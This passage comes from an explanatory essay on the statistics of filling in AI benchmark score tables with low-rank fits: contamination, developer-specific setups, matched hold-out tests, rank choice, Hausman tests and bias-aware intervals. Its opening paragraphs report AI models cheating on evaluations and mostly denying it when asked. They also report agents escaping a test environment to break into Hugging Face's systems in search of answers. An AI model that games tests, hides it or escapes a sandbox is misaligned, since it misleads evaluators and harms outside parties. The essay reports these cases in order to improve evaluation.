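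The developer's name doesn't reliably predict how often a model cheats either. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Capable models also still cheat on some kinds of task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

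Twenty models are too few to measure precisely how cheating relates to ability. If the two were unrelated, the correlation in a sample of 20 would have a standard error of about 0.23, so even a correlation of −0.4 could be due to chance. If the true correlation were −0.6, ability would account for only 36% of the variation in cheating.

Adding cheating rates to a large table of ability scores would not solve the problem. A rank-2 fit keeps the two factors that account for most of the variation, and a factor that affects only a few behaviour columns among 133 is unlikely to be one of them. The fit would then predict that a capable model behaves well because other capable models do, so an evaluator using it to find capable models that behave badly would miss them.

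### Gains without ability

A score can also rise without any improvement in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The researcher shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that developers eventually find the simplest way to raise a benchmark's score, which often isn't to improve the ability the benchmark is named after. Contamination, which means that a model's training data included the test questions, has a similar effect, as does cheating during the test. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

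If contamination adds 20 points to one score in the 30-by-10 table, the low-rank estimate keeps about 7 of them. This shrinkage helps an evaluator who wants to know the model's underlying ability, but it hides contamination from anyone who looks only at the completed table. A gap between the measured and fitted scores can be a sign of contamination, although a real specialised skill would produce the same gap.

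Contamination does more damage when evaluators use the affected score to predict others. If a model has five known scores and contamination adds 20 points to one of them, its average rises by 4 points, and BenchPress's predictions for every other benchmark rise by roughly the same amount. With 31 known scores, the average would rise by only 0.6 points. Predictions from a small set of well-known benchmarks are therefore the most vulnerable to contamination, which biases comparisons with an uncontaminated model on every task.

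Differences in test setup can have the same effect. Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark with prompts and tools its developer designed, but 70% with the standard setup. A score matrix can hold only one of these scores. For each model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one configuration, usually the one the developer emphasises. If the matrix contains the 90% and a rival's score from the standard setup, the comparison between the two models is off by 20 points before any fitting.

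The low-rank fit reduces a score difference caused by a developer's setup if the difference affects a single cell. If the setup adds about 5 points on every benchmark, the advantage looks the same as a higher general level, so the fit keeps nearly all of it and includes it in the predictions for missing scores. The evaluator would have to rerun some of the benchmarks with a common setup to find the difference.

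## How can an evaluator check whether the assumption is safe for a given comparison?

An evaluator can test the low-rank assumption on existing data by predicting hidden results, changing the rank, and comparing the low-rank estimate with the per-task one. These checks can reveal a large bias, but they will usually all miss one that is just big enough to reverse a close comparison. The evaluator therefore also needs estimates and intervals that allow for some bias.

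### Hide results like the one in dispute

According to *Optimal Transport with Heterogeneously Missing Data* (2025), the usual test is to hide known cells at random and predict them. This measures the error on a typical known cell, but a disputed comparison often involves an unusual one, such as a new model's score on a task that few models have run. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points on random cells and 9.2 points for a new model with one known score.

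A matched test recreates the conditions of the evaluator's decision. Suppose two new models have five known scores each, and the evaluator wants to know which is better at coding. The evaluator takes other recent models, keeps five scores for each, hides the rest, and removes every model released later. The evaluator then checks how accurately the method predicts the coding gap between pairs of these models, especially pairs that are as close as the two new models.

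Setting the test before seeing any errors helps keep an evaluator from adjusting it until the results look good. Zeng and Papailiopoulos set their test on new releases in advance, choosing the 27 models by release date and number of scores. But the test stopped at GPT-5.1, so it left out the newest models in their table, such as GPT-5.5.

Matched tests are usually small. If the evaluator has 12 suitable models and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the average error has a standard error of about 2 points, so a bias of less than 4 points would be hard to detect.

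When the data are votes, the evaluator can hide all of one model's votes on the disputed task and compare its predicted and actual numbers of wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have about 440 maths votes in the Arena data if every model appeared equally often. With that many votes, the evaluator could detect only biases above about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, even if the predictions had no sampling error. Hiding only some of the votes makes the test less sensitive, because the remaining votes pull the fit towards the model's true maths score.

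A matched test shows how well the method works on similar cells, but the disputed cell may still be an exception. The test also cannot detect the effect of developers withholding weak results.

### Repeat the comparison at other ranks

If the sign of the estimated gap depends on the rank, the low-rank estimate alone cannot show which model is ahead. This happens in the invented two-factor table, where the rank-1 estimate puts A ahead of B in maths but the rank-2 estimate puts B ahead.

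The ranks worth trying are those that predict hidden cells almost as well as the best rank does. The evaluator can find them by hiding scattered cells or blocks. Leaving out whole models does not work, as *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) explains, because the fit uses a model's scores to estimate its levels, so predictions of those same scores always appear to improve as the rank rises. For large tables, hiding blocks gives a more reliable choice of rank than hiding single cells, according to *Robust Rank Estimation for Noisy Matrices* (2025), though there are far more possible blocks to test.

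Including a rank or two above the best one is sensible. *Network cross-validation by edge sampling* (2016) says the reasonable goal is to avoid choosing too low a rank, and notes that hold-out tests offer no general protection against choosing one that is too high.

Suppose special training turns a model's 6-point deficit in maths into a 9-point lead. In a 30-by-10 table, the leverage formula implies that a low-rank fit keeps roughly 25% of the 15-point gain at rank 2, 37% at rank 3, 48% at rank 4 and 58% at rank 5. The estimated gaps are then −2.2, −0.5, +1.2 and +2.8 points. The steady rise and the change of sign are both warnings that the low-rank assumption may be unsafe for this comparison. But an evaluator who tried only ranks 2 and 3 would miss the change of sign, because both estimates put the model behind when it is actually ahead.

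Disagreement between completion methods can also suggest that a prediction is unreliable, and it is one of the inputs to BenchPress's risk score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median error of 2.51 points for the 40% of predictions with the lowest risk scores, 3.10 for the lowest 60%, and 4.6 for all predictions. Agreement between methods is therefore somewhat reassuring, but similar methods can share the same bias.

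### Compare it with the per-task estimate

Suppose the per-task estimate of Gemini's maths score is 0.80 and the low-rank estimate is 0.60. The difference of 0.20 could be noise or bias. *Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1976) gives a general test for this situation. It compares a noisier estimate that is unbiased whether or not an assumption holds with one that is efficient if the assumption holds but biased if it fails.

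The two estimates use the same data, so their errors are correlated. Hausman showed that, if the assumption holds, the variance of the difference between the estimates is the difference between their variances. This is because an efficient estimate must be uncorrelated with that difference. If it were correlated, adding or subtracting a small part of the difference would make the estimate more precise, so it would not have been efficient.

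With the Arena standard errors of 0.199 and 0.151 for a fifth of the votes, the difference has a standard error of

√(0.199² − 0.151²) = 0.13.

A test at the 5% level therefore flags only differences above 1.96 × 0.13, or about 0.25, so it does not flag the difference of 0.20. The test would detect a bias of 0.1 in the low-rank estimate only 12% of the time. The bias would have to be about 0.36 for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

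A bias of 0.1 can reverse the order of two models whose true scores are 0.05 apart. With all the Arena votes, it would also make the low-rank estimate less accurate than the per-task one, and the test would still fail to detect it about 59% of the time.

The low-rank estimate has the larger squared error once its bias exceeds the standard error of the difference. A bias equal to that standard error would be flagged only 17% of the time, regardless of the number of votes.

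In practice the threshold may be higher. The figures of 0.199 and 0.151 come from repeated samples, but an evaluator with one sample has to estimate the standard errors from that sample alone. The medians of these estimates were 0.274 and 0.163, which would raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.43.

The test is weakest when votes are scarce, which is when sharing across tasks is most attractive. The table applies the same formula to the average standard deviations that Li and colleagues report for their four Arena targets. The last column shows how an error as large as the threshold would change the predicted result of an even match. The thresholds are rough because one of the four targets is a probability.

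| Share of votes used | Per-task | Low-rank | Threshold | Even match becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.129 | 0.19 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.298 | 0.203 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 5% | 0.379 | 0.252 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 2% | 2.245 | 0.408 | 4.3 | 99% |

Passing the test therefore means little unless the standard error of the difference is known. According to Hausman, a small difference with a small standard error gives little reason to doubt the assumption, but a large standard error means that the test lacks power.

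Subtracting the variances is valid only if the low-rank estimate is efficient. Arellano (1993) notes that the subtraction can fail when errors have unequal variances or are correlated. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues' whitened estimator varied more than the per-task one, so the subtraction would give a negative variance. The general formula for the variance of the difference adds the two estimates' variances and subtracts twice their covariance. An evaluator can avoid working out the covariance by resampling the votes many times, computing both estimates each time, and measuring the variance of their difference.

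Hausman's test can also combine many differences into one joint test. In the Arena table, the rank-3 assumption reduces 290 free numbers to 108, so it rules out 182 independent patterns. By a rough calculation, a joint test would usually detect typical departures of half a standard error in each pattern. The low-rank estimate still improves average accuracy until those departures reach about one standard error, so a significant result alone is not a reason to reject the estimate. A nonsignificant result does not show that the assumption is safe for the disputed cell, because a departure in one cell has little effect on a total over 182 patterns.

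### Averaging the two estimates

Instead of choosing between the two estimates, an evaluator can average them:

compromise = w × per-task + (1 − w) × low-rank, with w = b² / (b² + V).

b is the typical size of the low-rank estimate's bias, and V is the variance of the per-task estimate minus that of the low-rank estimate. If the low-rank estimate is efficient apart from its bias, this weight minimizes the expected squared error. As data accumulate, V shrinks and the per-task estimate gets more weight.

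The idea comes from small-area estimation, a branch of survey statistics. Fay and Herriot (1979) estimated incomes in small American towns and villages, where the census sample included few households. They averaged each place's own survey result with a prediction from other data, giving the survey result more weight where it was more precise.

For Gemini's maths score, V is about 0.017 (0.13²). If the typical bias is 0.1, w is 0.01/0.027 = 0.37, and the compromise between 0.80 and 0.60 is 0.67. Its root-mean-square error is 0.17, compared with 0.18 for the low-rank estimate and 0.20 for the per-task one. If both variances are inversely proportional to the number of votes, w would be 0.13 with a twentieth of the Arena votes and 0.75 with all of them.

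An evaluator can estimate b from the whole table, though a single cell gives almost no information about it. The average squared difference between the two estimates across the table should equal V plus the typical squared bias. If the average is 0.027 and V is 0.017, the typical squared bias is 0.010, which gives b = 0.1. If the average is smaller than V, the evaluator can set b to zero, although a small bias may still exist.

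The compromise works well on average but less well for models with unusually large bias. For example, if a specialised model has a bias of 0.4 when 0.1 is typical, a weight of 0.37 leaves a bias of 0.25.

### Intervals that allow for bias and for the choice of rank

In the example, the compromise has a standard error of 0.16, so an ordinary 95% interval, which ignores bias, extends 0.31 each way. If the low-rank estimate could have a bias of up to 0.1, the compromise could have a bias of up to 0.06, and the interval must extend 0.33 each way to keep its coverage. If the low-rank estimate's bias could be as large as 0.2, the interval must extend 0.39 each way at the same weight, which makes it no narrower than the per-task interval. The gain in precision therefore depends on a limit on the bias, which an evaluator cannot establish from the disputed cell's own data.

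Using the low-rank interval whenever Hausman's test passes does not solve this problem. With a bias of 0.25, the test for Gemini's score would pass about half the time. In those cases the low-rank interval would contain the true value only 62% of the time.

Choosing the rank from the same data adds another source of error. Suppose the estimated gap averages 0.40 at rank 2 and 0.60 at rank 3, with a standard error of 0.10 at either rank, and the true gap is 0.60. If chance variation leads the evaluator to choose each rank half the time, the estimates vary more than the standard error of 0.10 implies. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true gap 95% of the time at rank 3 but only 48% of the time at rank 2, which averages to about 72%.

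Li and colleagues did not choose the rank afresh from each sample, so their coverage figures for Arena leave out this error. They also found satisfactory coverage in simulated tables with ranks from 2 to 10, but those simulations did not test the effect of choosing the wrong rank.

One remedy is to choose the rank from separate data, such as older votes. Another is to list the plausible ranks in advance and report a range that covers the intervals for all of them. With estimates of 0.40 and 0.60, the range would run from 0.20 to 0.80. It has at least 95% coverage if the interval for at least one listed rank is valid. Redrawing the votes and choosing the rank again each time captures the extra variation from choosing the rank, but doesn't remove the bias from too low a rank.

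### When to collect more data

For a single disputed comparison, an evaluator can collect a few dozen more direct votes instead of relying on the low-rank assumption. In the 20% Arena samples, Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4 in maths had a standard error of 0.248 with the per-task estimate and 0.203 with the low-rank one. Information is one over the squared standard error, so the per-task estimate has 16.3 and the low-rank one has 24.3. Each direct vote between the two models adds about 0.227, so 35 more votes would make the per-task estimate as precise as the low-rank one, without the risk of bias from a wrong low-rank assumption.

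The comparison between Gemini and o3 in technical coding is closer, so it would need more votes. The evaluator would need about 220 extra direct votes for an 80% chance of detecting the lead of 0.273 with the per-task method.

Sharing information across tasks is more valuable when there are many comparisons to make. Without it, matching the low-rank fit's precision throughout the table would take about 8,000 more votes than the 16,230 in each sample. An evaluator can sensibly use the low-rank fit to find the close or doubtful comparisons, then put the remaining budget into collecting more data on those. For benchmarks, the evaluator would run both models on the same random questions. The number of new votes or questions should be fixed in advance.

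### What to publish

An evaluator should report a low-rank result beside the per-task estimate and the number of votes or questions that estimate is based on. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.52 in a low-rank fit and by 0.45 in a per-task fit, and the standard errors are the same as in the Gemini–Claude comparison.

| Estimate | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task | 0.45 | −0.04 to 0.94 |
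| Low-rank, assuming no bias | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.92 |
| Low-rank, bias of up to 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.08 to 0.96 |
| Low-rank, bias of up to 0.2 | 0.52 | −0.01 to 1.05 |

The conclusion that A is better holds only if the bias is below about 0.19. Publishing that limit lets readers judge whether a larger bias is plausible. If it is, the right verdict is "unresolved", which Li and colleagues allow as an outcome when they certify the top models.

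The evaluator should also report the rank, how they chose it, the results at neighbouring ranks and the errors in the matched test. They should say whether the interval covers this comparison alone or all the comparisons tested.

Evaluators should clearly label which scores were measured and which were predicted. In the data that Zeng and Papailiopoulos released, each score comes with its source, the run settings and any conflicting values they found. For GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, for example, they record 100% from OpenAI's announcement and note a conflicting 99% from a model card.
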